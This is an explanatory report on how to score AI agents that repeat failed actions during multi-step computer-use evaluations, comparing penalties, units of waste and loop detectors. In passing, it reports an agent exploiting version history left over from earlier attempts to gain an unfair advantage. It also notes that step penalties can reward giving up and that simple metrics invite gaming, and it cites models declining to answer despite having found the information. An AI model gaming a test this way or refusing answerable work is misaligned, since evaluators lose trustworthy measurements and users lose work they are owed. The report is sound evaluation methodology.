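# Scoring Repeated Failed Actions in Multi-Step AI Agent Evaluations

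## What an agent evaluation records and scores

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by clicking in a browser, typing into a spreadsheet or running a command. After each action, the agent receives the result and chooses its next action. An agent evaluation tests an agent on a task that takes many actions. The evaluator sets up a computer, gives the agent an instruction, lets it work and scores the attempt.

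Repeating the same action is one of the most common ways smaller models fail these tests. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 attempts by a small web agent according to how each one ended. In 29 of them, the agent had clicked the same spot at least four times while the page did not change. Most evaluations score such an attempt the same as any other failure or, if the agent eventually succeeds, the same as a success without the repetition. Whoever writes the scoring rule has to decide whether wasted actions should lower the score, and if so by how much.

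### One office task in eight steps

In an invented example task, an agent is instructed to submit a draft travel claim for March in a company's expense portal and charge it to the Sales cost centre. It starts on the portal's home page. The task is loosely modelled on the expense-claim workflow in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, but is much shorter.

| Step | Action | What the next screenshot shows |
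|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "My claims" | A list of drafts |
| 2 | Click the March claim | The lower half of a form, with a Submit button |
| 3 | Click Submit | No change |
| 4 | Click Submit | No change |
| 5 | Click Submit | No change |
| 6 | Scroll up | An empty "Cost centre" field |
| 7 | Choose "Sales" in that field | The field, now filled in |
| 8 | Click Submit | A confirmation with a claim number |

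Each row is a step, meaning one action that the agent takes in the environment. After each step, the environment returns an observation, which is a screenshot in this case and the text of a page or the output of a command in other tests. A run is the full record of one attempt at one task. Papers often call it a trajectory, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls it a transcript. Here the run ends after step 8, when the agent reports that it has finished.

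If the agent had kept clicking, a step limit or a rule against repetition would have ended the run. Evaluators stop a run after a set number of steps. Tang and colleagues allowed 30, while *OSWorld 2.0* has limits of 150, 300 and 500. Some test software also stops agents that repeat themselves. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes two web agents whose software halts a run when the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same observation. That rule allows three dead clicks, but a few more would have made the agent fail the task. But reaching a step limit is poor evidence that an agent wasted steps. In 8 of the 100 *BrowserForge* runs, the agent used all 30 steps while still making plausible progress.

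*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a task in the original OSWorld, the desktop benchmark that *OSWorld 2.0* extends, as an instruction, a saved snapshot of a virtual machine and a script that inspects the machine afterwards to score the run. For the expense claim, the script would query the portal's database for a March claim with the status "submitted" and the cost centre "Sales". This final-state check does not rely on the agent's own report, which may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. The three dead clicks do not affect the result either, so the office run passes with a score of 1.

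A little notation makes plain what this leaves out. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, a study of how fast computer-use agents work, write the score of a task as

$$r = V(\tau, s^T)$$

where $\tau$ is the run, $s^T$ is the state of the computer at the end and $V$ is the checking function. Outcome scoring uses only $s^T$. Process scoring uses $\tau$ as well, or instead. Any penalty for wasted steps is process scoring, because two runs can reach an identical $s^T$ by very different routes.

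Anthropic's engineers advise evaluators to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid routes that the designer did not foresee. They object specifically to checks that require particular tool calls in a particular order. Most of that objection does not apply to deducting points when an agent clicks a dead button a third time, because the agent is still free to choose its route. The objection applies more to deducting points for the total number of steps, because someone must first decide how many steps the task should take. Their guide also lists the number of turns among the quantities worth tracking, and an evaluator can record the process without grading it.

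### What success rate leaves out

Success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes, regardless of how many steps it takes. Suppose an agent's four runs are a success in 10 steps, a success in 50, a failure in 5 and a failure in 50. The runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the success rate is 50%. It would still be 50% if both successes had taken 10 steps, or if both failures had taken 50.

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve during a run, argues that a single pass/fail result scores an immediate success the same as one that came after long exploration. Agents with the same score can differ widely in how many steps they take. Aggarwal and colleagues ran dozens of agent configurations on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, and four tied for the highest mean score, 91.6%. Counting failed tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting averaged 7.1 steps per task, compared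 with 16.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low, 19.9 for Claude Opus 5 at high, and 27.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* counts each request to the computer as one step, even if the request bundles several actions, such as clicking a field, typing a word and pressing Enter. By that count, GPT-6 Astra averages fewer than half as many steps as Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. But they average almost the same number of individual actions, 19.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 20.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bundling saves GPT-6 Astra time without reducing the number of actions it takes. A scoring rule therefore has to define "step" first, and this report counts each individual action as one step.

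A score of zero does not show how far the agent got or how many steps it took. Many evaluators now measure how far it got. *OSWorld 2.0* criticizes pass/fail marking for giving the same score to an agent that makes no meaningful progress and one that does most of the work but misses a final verification. It instead awards partial credit, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. Those checkpoints still examine the final state, so partial credit, like success rate, does not distinguish an agent that leaves the expense claim untouched after 5 steps from one that leaves it untouched after 50.

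### Repeats, loops, restarts and retries

A step count measures how long a run was but does not show which steps were wasted, and several different kinds of events can lengthen a run.

A repeated failed action is an action that the agent takes again, in an unchanged situation, after it has failed. The office run contains two, at steps 4 and 5. Step 3 also failed, but it doesn't count as a repeat because nothing on the screen had yet shown that the button did not work. Step 8 is the same click, but it doesn't count either because step 7 had changed the form.

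Published thresholds for reporting repetition differ. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts the same tool call with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns, and reports it in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. The office run meets that threshold but not the *BrowserForge* threshold of four clicks. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which studies how agents behave once they are stuck, also starts at the third repetition, on the grounds that three tries exceed ordinary human trial and error.

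In a loop, the agent returns to an earlier state and repeats the same sequence without progress. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science software, describes an agent that had to open a file through an import dialogue but kept alternating between two neighbouring entries in the left-hand panel. The screen at step 49 was identical to the screen at step 45, and the agent reached the step limit with the dialogue still open. No two consecutive clicks were the same, so a search for identical consecutive actions would have missed the loop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a step loop more broadly, as a group of steps that repeats the same action or the same intent without advancing the task.

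*TIDE* calls a single return to an earlier state a cycle, and reserves "loop" for a cycle that the agent immediately repeats. After one cycle, an agent may take a new path, as people do when they search a set of menus. The amount of looping under this definition varies widely between models. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, loops made up 63.3% of the actions of Mistral-7B, an older small model, and 0.0% of those of DeepSeek-V3.2.

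Newer and larger models can also repeat failed actions. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview at low reasoning effort repeatedly tried and failed to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, although ordinary text entry was available. It needed 56 model calls per task and scored 33.6% at that setting, compared with about 33 calls and 57.6% at medium effort.

A restart is a return to the starting state, and how it is recorded depends on whether the agent or the evaluator makes it. If the agent abandons the claim form at step 5 and goes back to the portal's home page, the restart is part of the run, and every earlier step still counts. If the evaluator resets the machine and lets the agent try again from the beginning, that is a new attempt with its own record. Anthropic recommends several such attempts per task, because a model's output varies between attempts. It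 also recommends a clean environment for each one. Data left over from earlier attempts can make the comparison unfair. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier attempts.

Test software also retries tasks, for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the virtual machine crashes at step 4, it makes sense to run the task again without penalizing the agent. Aggarwal and colleagues do this for infrastructure failures, but when the agent itself fails, the run ends and goes to the checker.

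Failures that produce no error message are hard to score. The same team tested harnesses, the programs that pass a model's chosen actions to the computer, and found one that did nothing when a model requested a middle-click. In the record of such a run, the agent clicks, nothing happens, and it clicks again. This looks the same as the office agent clicking its unresponsive button, but here the evaluator is at fault.

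Useful exploration consists of steps that give the agent information it needs without themselves bringing the task closer to completion. Scrolling up at step 6 changed nothing in the claim, but the agent would not have found the empty field without it. Even a second look at an apparently unchanged screen can be useful. Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast mode that returned screenshots within milliseconds, where the usual software takes two to three seconds. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialogue and received a screenshot without it, because the application had not yet redrawn the window. The agent requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and that one showed the dialogue. Across all tasks, the fast mode raised the same agent's average from 5.9 to 8.2 of the study's bundled steps, with almost no change in score. A rule that penalized every extra step would have marked the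 agent down because the test setup had changed.

### Charging a step or charging the run

An evaluator can penalise waste in two ways. A step-level penalty is a deduction for individual steps, while a run-level penalty is a deduction or discount that the evaluator computes once, from the whole run.

The office run shows how step-level and run-level rules differ, using invented rates. A step-level rule that subtracts 0.05 for each repeated failed action gives the run a score of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90. A run-level rule could multiply the score by a reference step count divided by the number of steps taken. If people usually do the task in six steps, the run scores 6/8 = 0.75. Suppose instead that after one failed click the agent opens the portal's help page, learns that the form needs a cost centre, goes back and finishes, again in eight steps. The step-level score rises to 1.00 because the agent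 repeated no failed actions, but the run-level score stays at 0.75. This run-level rule is easy to apply because it needs no judgement about any single step, but for the same reason it penalises a step spent reading the help page as much as a repeated click on a dead button.

Either kind of penalty can add information that success rate omits. Subtracting 0.01 for every step in the four runs described earlier changes their scores from 1, 1, 0 and 0 to 0.90, 0.50, −0.05 and −0.50. The quick success now scores higher than the slow one, but the quick failure also scores well above the slow failure, and it isn't obvious that it should.

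The central difficulty is that the same per-step penalty can rank an agent that never succeeds above one that sometimes does. For example, on ten hard tasks, one agent might take 50 steps on each and complete three, while another stops after 5 steps on each and completes none. The first agent would average −0.20 and the second −0.05.

Giving up is also too common for evaluators to ignore. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model gave up more often than it repeated itself, and repetition often appeared to trigger giving up. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), which describes an agent with a built-in loop breaker, treats the two behaviours separately. The agent must change its strategy when the same screen recurs three times without progress, but it may stop only if it has separate evidence that the task is infeasible. A flat penalty per step doesn't require such evidence,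 so an agent can minimise the penalty by stopping.

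## Deciding whether wasted steps belong in the score

Because a per-step penalty can reward giving up, an evaluator needs a good reason to include one, and that reason has to come from the claim the score will support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a test's validity depends partly on what people conclude from it. In their example, an AI system's accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability.

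The office run could likewise support at least four claims about the agent, and the two repeated clicks count against only some of them.

### Four claims about one run

| Claim about the agent | What to do with wasted steps |
|---|---|
| It can do the task | Leave them out of the score and report them separately |
| It can do the task within a budget | Count a success only if the run stays within the budget, and deduct nothing else |
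| It works as efficiently as a person | Count every step beyond the human figure |
| It works safely where failed actions do damage | Deduct for the damage, action by action |

A quick way to decide is to imagine the run without its wasted steps and see whether the claim becomes more convincing. Without the two repeated clicks, the office run has six steps and ends with the same submitted expense claim. "The agent can submit an expense claim" is equally true of both versions, so a score of 0.90 would express a doubt that nobody has. This matters most for dangerous tasks. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can break into a server, an agent that gets in after forty failed attempts can do it, and a deduction for the forty would understate the risk. (If defenders would notice forty attempts, the claim should be that the agent can break in undetected, and then the attempts do count.)

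A budget works as a threshold. The office run passes with a budget of ten steps and fails with a budget of seven. Someone who can allow ten steps doesn't need a further deduction to separate eight steps from six. But the budget has to reflect a real limit on steps. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't fit the setting. If an evaluator chose seven steps only because that limit spreads the agents out on a leaderboard, the result would mean little to a company that can allow fifty.

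When an evaluation compares an agent with people, every extra step counts, whether the agent clicked a button that does nothing or opened a help page that a practised employee would not have needed. Deducting points only for repeated failed actions would be too narrow for this comparison because it would miss steps like opening the help page.

The safety claim is the strongest case for a step-level penalty. Suppose the task is to pay a supplier €40, and the Pay button works but the page doesn't update. The agent clicks it three times and pays €120. On the screen, the second and third clicks look like the dead clicks in the office run, but each one sends another €40. If the final-state check covers the supplier's account, the run will fail because of the overpayment, and a deduction for the clicks would punish the same mistake twice. The penalty is more useful when the final state doesn't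 show the damage, for example when three wrong passwords lock a colleague out for an hour.

Counting repeats is still a poor way to measure harm, because a single action can be harmful. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 runs from nine models on nine benchmarks and used language models to search the logs of four of those benchmarks. They found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, an error that a rule against repetition would not have caught.

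### Construct validity and its two failures

A construct is the ability or property that an evaluator wants a score to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about that construct. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, from criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly. Whether an agent submits March expense claims in a particular portal within ten steps is a criterion. An evaluator who claims that the agent is good at office work is making a claim about a construct, and has to explain why the score is evidence for it.

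A score can fail as a measure of a construct in two ways. It can leave out part of the construct, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls construct underrepresentation, or it can include something irrelevant, which the guidelines call construct-irrelevant variance.

Success rate is too narrow to support a claim that an agent is an efficient office assistant, because efficiency has no effect on the score. A penalised score is too broad if the claim is only that the agent can do office tasks. Some of the variation then comes from habits and circumstances unrelated to the claim, including the harness fault described earlier, in which the software ignored middle-clicks.

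Deducting points for wasted steps can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A completes 80 of 100 tasks but wastes many steps and loses an average of 0.30 points per success, while agent B completes 65 and loses an average of only 0.05. A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.62. This ranking may well be right about which agent makes better use of its steps, but it is wrong about which can complete more tasks.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, and two of their recommendations apply to penalties for wasted steps. They advise evaluators to measure the parts of a composite construct separately, which matters because 61.2% of the benchmarks defined their construct as a composite. They also advise measuring only the construct. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require output formats that models may find difficult in themselves, and Bean and colleagues suggest allowing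 retries so that formatting skill doesn't distort the result. A flat penalty per step works against this advice, because an agent that omits a bracket from a tool call and then resends it correctly still loses points for the formatting error.

Copying a published benchmark's rule isn't enough to justify including or excluding wasted steps from the score, because only 53.4% of the reviewed articles presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

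Designers of agent tests often combine several constructs without saying so. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes between whether an agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. An evaluation method may track some of these much better than others. Wasted steps would be a fourth attribute, and it may not vary with the other three.

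### What to count as waste

An evaluator who wants to penalise or report waste needs a unit for it, such as steps, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), money, time or harm. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal et al., September 2026) shows that the ranking of two agents can reverse depending on the unit.

The study tested 56 agent configurations on OSWorld and 21 on OSWorld 2.0, all with the same virtual-machine setup, because differences between test machines can distort speed comparisons. To save time, the team used 50 of 295 eligible OSWorld tasks. To check that selection, they left out one model at a time, chose tasks using the other models' results, and predicted the left-out model's full score. The predictions were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Timing ran from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit, so it excluded machine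 setup and scoring.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, run at three levels of reasoning effort, gave these averages per task:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Individual actions | Model calls | Tokens generated | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 40.3 | 56.0 | 1,598 | 492 s | $1.40 |
| Medium | 57.6% | 30.7 | 32.5 | 4,125 | 268 s | $0.59 |
| High | 59.6% | 34.6 | 37.9 | 5,167 | 337 s | $0.81 |

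Low effort generated the fewest tokens but was the most wasteful setting by every other measure, taking 1.8 times as long and costing 2.4 times as much as medium effort. The extra cost probably came from input, since each call also sends the model material to read, such as screenshots. A penalty on generated tokens would therefore have favoured low effort, where the agent kept repeating failed actions, and penalised the reasoning that helped it avoid them.

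The word "steps" is ambiguous in this study. Its text describes 56.0 and 32.5 as steps, but its detailed results list them as model calls, some of which did nothing on the desktop. Low effort needed 72% more model calls than medium, but only 31% more individual actions, the unit this report uses.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from repeated failed actions, because Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many there were. The averages also include failed tasks, and an agent that fails more often may take more steps because it is still trying. Aggarwal and colleagues measured variation between repeated evaluations only for GPT-6 Astra, whose score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A gap of 24 points is therefore unlikely to be noise, though a weaker model may vary more.

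Each unit is also affected by something other than the agent's behaviour. Step counts depend on how the agent groups its actions. When the team limited GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort to one action between screenshots, the model achieved the same score with fewer actions per task (16.5 instead of 19.9) but took longer (183 seconds instead of 127). Counting steps would therefore make the restricted agent look more efficient, even though it was slower.

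The time a task takes depends partly on the speed of the provider's servers. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 took 86 seconds per task and GPT-6 Astra took 90. But Claude Opus 5 generated more tokens, and when the team recalculated the times as if both models generated 100 tokens per second, GPT-6 Astra was faster.

The dollar cost of a task depends on prices, which providers can change at any time. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort tied on score, took almost the same number of actions, and both needed 127 seconds per task. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.11 per task, while GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71.

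None of these units measures harm. An evaluator has to judge harm separately for each task, for instance by deciding how bad a duplicate payment is compared with a locked account. These judgments take work and can be disputed, but an evaluator who only counted clicks would treat the two outcomes as equal.

The best unit is usually the resource that the waste takes from someone, such as a waiting user's time or the money of a company that runs thousands of tasks a day. If the waste affects nobody and the evaluator only wants to compare how agents behave, individual actions are the safest choice, since prices and server speed don't affect them. However, easily counted units encourage gaming. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials warn about metrics such as speed and token counts, which a model can optimise without improving the human skill that the trial is supposed to measure.

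### How common repetition and early stopping are

Whether to score wasted steps would matter little if agents rarely repeated themselves. Cemri and colleagues (2025) include step repetition and premature termination in MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. MAST covers 1,642 run records from seven frameworks and has 14 failure modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's three groups of failures as system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Step repetition falls under system design and premature termination under task verification.

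*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify the failures of agents that carry out investigations. It presents 15.7% for step repetition and 6.2% for premature termination as rates in its own runs. These are hard to reconcile with its finding that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and that another model had more than twice as many instances of repetition. The 15.7% may be a share of all the failures found, or a figure taken from MAST's data. MAST's percentages have also changed between revisions, and *Maat* (2026) omits them for that reason.

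The 71% and 59% are more useful to someone writing a scoring rule. In those runs, a penalty on step repetition would have applied to successful runs more often than failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring. MAST's category also includes steps that worked the first time but that the agent then repeated without progress, so the rate of repeated failed actions in the same runs could be much lower.

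*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy for teams whose agents work for different parties and keep private information. The taxonomy includes a form of premature termination, in which an agent files its result while a request is still outstanding. It leaves out step repetition on the grounds that this failure requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. That reasoning doesn't apply to agents working alone. The small web agent in *BrowserForge* shared its context with no other agent, and it still often got stuck clicking the same unresponsive spot.

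There is less evidence on early stopping, but one finding by Kapoor and colleagues shows how easily an evaluator can cause it. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then lost accuracy because they declined to answer even when they had found the right information but weren't sure it was sufficient.

### Is efficiency part of ability?

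One position is that an agent that needs far more steps than necessary is less able, even if it eventually succeeds. Suppose the expense portal's archive is behind one of 40 unlabelled menu entries. One agent reads the help page and goes straight to the right entry. Another clicks the entries in turn and needs 20.5 clicks on average. Both always succeed with a limit of 50 steps, but with a limit of 10, the second agent succeeds only a quarter of the time. Its perfect score under the longer limit depended on having enough clicks to try every entry, which the success rate doesn't show.

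This argument is strongest for tasks that test whether an agent can work out something unfamiliar, so ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of new interactive games, compares agents' action counts with people's. But the argument supports counting all steps and gives little reason for a special deduction for repeats, because the agent that tries all 40 entries never repeats a failed action and would get full marks under a rule against repetition.

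The opposing view, which much current practice follows, is that efficiency is a separate property and should not lower an estimate of what an agent can do. When Bean and colleagues selected benchmarks of language-model capabilities, they excluded articles that covered only technical matters such as inference speed or energy consumption. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost, and Aggarwal and colleagues report score, time and cost separately. Both teams identify the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

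Reporting score and cost separately avoids having to decide how many points to deduct per dollar. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9% at $2.91. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks higher if the deduction is more than about 3.4 percentage points per dollar, and GPT-6 Astra ranks higher if it is less. The right deduction depends on what a completed task is worth to each buyer, which the runs don't measure.

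Success rate already reflects some waste. If an agent spends its steps on key combinations that never enter any text, it is likely to fail the task, which lowers its success rate. Deducting points for the wasted steps in that failed run counts the same weakness twice. A penalty adds the most information about successful runs, where waste would otherwise not affect the score.

For most capability claims, evaluators should by default leave waste out of the score and report it next to the success rate. A penalty belongs in the score when the claim is about efficiency or damage, or when the task is meant to measure how quickly an agent can make sense of something new. Even then, evaluators should also publish the unpenalised success rate, because a combined score of 0.56 could mean that the agent completed 56 of 100 tasks cleanly or 80 wastefully.

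## Identifying repeated failed actions in a run

To penalise or report repeated failed actions, an evaluator needs a program that finds them in the record of a run. The strictest detectors look for identical actions. Looser ones compare text or screens for similarity, and the loosest ask a language model whether the agent was repeating itself without making progress. Looser detectors can catch repeats that differ in small details, which strict ones miss, but they can also flag useful work.

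### Identical actions and unchanged states

The simplest rule flags any action repeated with the same arguments, such as a click on the same spot or a command with the same text. In the eight-step office run, it correctly flags steps 4 and 5, the two repeated clicks on the unresponsive Submit button, but it also wrongly flags step 8, where the same click submits the completed form.

Comparing the results of the actions as well removes this error. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study of agents that call software tools, mark step $t$ as a repeat when

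$$(\kappa(a_t), o_t) = (\kappa(a_i), o_i) \quad \text{for some earlier step } i$$

where $a_t$ is the tool call, $o_t$ is the observation it returned, and $\kappa$ puts calls into a standard format so that differences in formatting don't matter. This rule flags steps 4 and 5 but not step 8, which brings up a confirmation instead of an unchanged form.

The earlier step can be anywhere in the run. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a more lenient rule. According to Chen and colleagues, it treats an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row, so it would not flag the office agent's three clicks. A high threshold makes sense for software that may interrupt a run, but a score based on it would miss any shorter repetition.

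Two observations can match even when the situation has changed. Suppose a coding agent runs a test, edits a file, and gets the same error when it runs the test again. The *DeLoop* rule flags the second test, although the agent needed it to learn that the edit hadn't worked. An evaluator who controls the environment can avoid this by comparing states, for example with a fingerprint of all the files before and after each step. The second test then doesn't count as a repeat, because the edit changed the fingerprint.

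The evaluator has to check for both a matching action and an unchanged state, and the state should include what the agent can see. Checking only for unchanged states would be too broad. In the office run, it would flag the first click on Submit and, if the fingerprint covered only the portal's database, the useful scroll at step 6.

A repeated action may not have failed. In the main example in *DeLoop*, an agent searches a grid for an unvisited server three times without marking the server it has found. Every search works, so the second and third are wasted steps rather than repeated failed actions. An evaluator who wants to count only failures has to add a test for failure, such as checking for an error message or a button press with no effect.

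### Returns to an earlier state

An agent can also go round in circles without taking the same action twice in a row, for example by opening a menu, closing it and opening it again. *TIDE* detects this by treating a run as a path through states. It first looks for cycles, which it writes as

$$l_{ij} = [s_i, a_i, \ldots, a_{j-1}, s_j], \qquad s_i = s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the state before action $a_i$. The path leaves a state and returns to exactly the same state without visiting any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is a one-step cycle.

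A cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately follows an identical cycle, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is the number of steps in loops divided by the number of steps in the run.

For example, suppose an agent opens and closes the same menu four times in a row during a 20-step run, and the other 12 steps contain no loops. The first opening and closing is only a cycle, and the other three are two-step loops, so the loop ratio is 6/20, or 30%. In the office run, the first dead click is a one-step cycle and the next two are loops, so the ratio is 2/8, or 25%.

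The 30% figure assumes that each step counts at most once. Read literally, the published formula also counts the overlapping cycles that start with the menu open, and gives 10/20, or 50%. The *TIDE* pseudocode appears to give 0, because it moves its reference point at every revisited state and so detects only one-step loops. Anyone who implements the measure should test it on a small example like this one and publish the counting rule with the results.

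The definition also misses some repeated failures. If an agent alternates between two buttons that do nothing, every click is a one-step cycle, but no click immediately follows an identical one. The two clicks can't form a two-step cycle either, because a cycle may not contain a smaller one. The loop ratio stays at zero however long the agent continues, whereas the *DeLoop* rule would flag every click after the first on each button.

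Another approach looks for repeated action sequences and ignores the states. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of an agent that tries to open a mechanical puzzle, counts any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in the same trial. The occurrences don't have to be consecutive, so the rule can find a loop that the agent interrupts and resumes. But it would also flag an agent that correctly opens, edits and saves several records.

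Applied to the office run, these rules give different results:

| Rule | Steps flagged |
|---|---|
| Same action as any earlier step | 4, 5, 8 |
| Same action and same observation (*DeLoop*) | 4, 5 |
| Same action and observation four times in a row (OpenHands) | None |
| Same cycle twice in succession (*TIDE*) | 4, 5 |
| Recurring sequence of three actions (*Probing an Embodied LLM*) | None |

*TIDE* measured the loop ratio of 17 models in five environments. BlocksWorld is a block-stacking puzzle, AlfWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The other two are Sudoku and FrozenLake. These are the results for seven of the models:

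| Model | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | AlfWorld | Sudoku | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 51.0% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
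| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

How often a model loops depends heavily on the task. Phi-4-reasoning rarely loops in the first four environments, but loops account for more than a third of its actions in WebShop. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family loop less. That is true of the two Qwen models in three environments, but the larger one loops slightly more in AlfWorld and noticeably more in FrozenLake.

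An agent can have a low loop ratio and still be inefficient, because it can fail by trying a new wrong move every time. In FrozenLake, *TIDE* found that runs with more looping tended to score lower on its measure of how early agents succeed, but some runs with little looping also scored poorly. Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of 5.4% and solved 12% of the games, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a ratio of 37.7% and solved 61%.

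*DeLoop* provides a more direct test because Chen and colleagues trained agents to stop repeating themselves. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of runs with at least one repeat fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Runs with repeats failed more often than runs without them in all six models compared, but the Qwen3-8B result suggests that repetition is sometimes only a symptom of a task the agent can't do.

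### Rewording and similarity rules

Exact matching misses a repeated action if any detail changes. An agent whose search finds nothing can add "please" or swap two words, and the new search no longer matches the old one. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the detector, because language models vary their wording anyway. Moving a click by one pixel has the same effect.

To catch reworded searches, *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) divides the number of words that appear in both of two searches by the number that appear in either, and flags a repeated search when the result is above 0.8. Word order doesn't affect the result, so a search that only reorders the words of an earlier one is still flagged.

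The rule can still miss a repeated search if the agent replaces one word with a synonym. If two searches each contain $n$ different words and differ in one of them, their overlap is $(n-1)/(n+1)$. For five-word searches this is 4/6, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The overlap exceeds 0.8 only when the searches have at least ten words. At that length, the rule can also flag searches that the agent has good reason to make. For example, changing only the date in a ten-word flight search gives an overlap above 0.8, although the agent may have good reason to check another day.

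Comparing screens also requires some tolerance, because a clock or a blinking cursor can make two otherwise identical screenshots differ. *TIDE* uses an image model to turn each screenshot into a list of numbers, and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity is at least 0.999. With this rule, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate computers, had a loop ratio of 21.3% on OSWorld and 44.8% on a set of phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% on OSWorld but 21.6% on a set of Windows tasks. *TIDE* applies no tolerance to actions in these tests, so a one-pixel difference between clicks can keep a loop from being counted.

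Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, allow for small differences in both. They studied GTA1, an agent in which one model plans an action in words and a second model, called the grounding model, converts it into screen coordinates. They consider the agent to be in a loop when two neighbouring steps share at least two of four features:

- similar text from the planning model
- similar action text
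- clicks within 50 pixels of each other
- screenshots that match to within 5% of pixels

They applied this rule to failed runs of more than 50 steps and attributed 66% of the steps to loops caused by misplaced clicks. The agent recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37%, and reached the step limit in the remaining 9%.

In one Chrome task, for example, the agent had to make Bing the default search engine. It failed after 100 steps, 72 of which it spent in ten loops. In the longest loop, from step 23 to step 41, the planning model correctly chose to click the list of search engines in the settings, but the grounding model kept placing the click near the browser's tab bar. The planning model detected that the list hadn't changed, but kept trying for 18 steps before abandoning that approach. That loop alone cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes.

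The 66% applies only to long failed runs, where loops are most likely, and the whole study covered 39 tasks, so it doesn't show that agents waste two thirds of their steps in general. The rule can also flag ordinary work as a loop. An agent that fills in a spreadsheet column clicks within 50 pixels of its last click, and each entry changes only a small part of the screen. Those two similarities are enough for the rule to count a loop, even if every entry is correct. Abhyankar and colleagues report the 66% without an error rate for the rule, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

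*CURA* (2026), which describes a warning system for computer-use agents, compared a rule with manual review. The rule flagged a run if a sequence of three actions occurred at least three times over more than 40 steps, and at most 8 of the last 20 actions were new. It agreed with manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed loops in which an agent rotated through different wrong approaches, so no sequence recurred.

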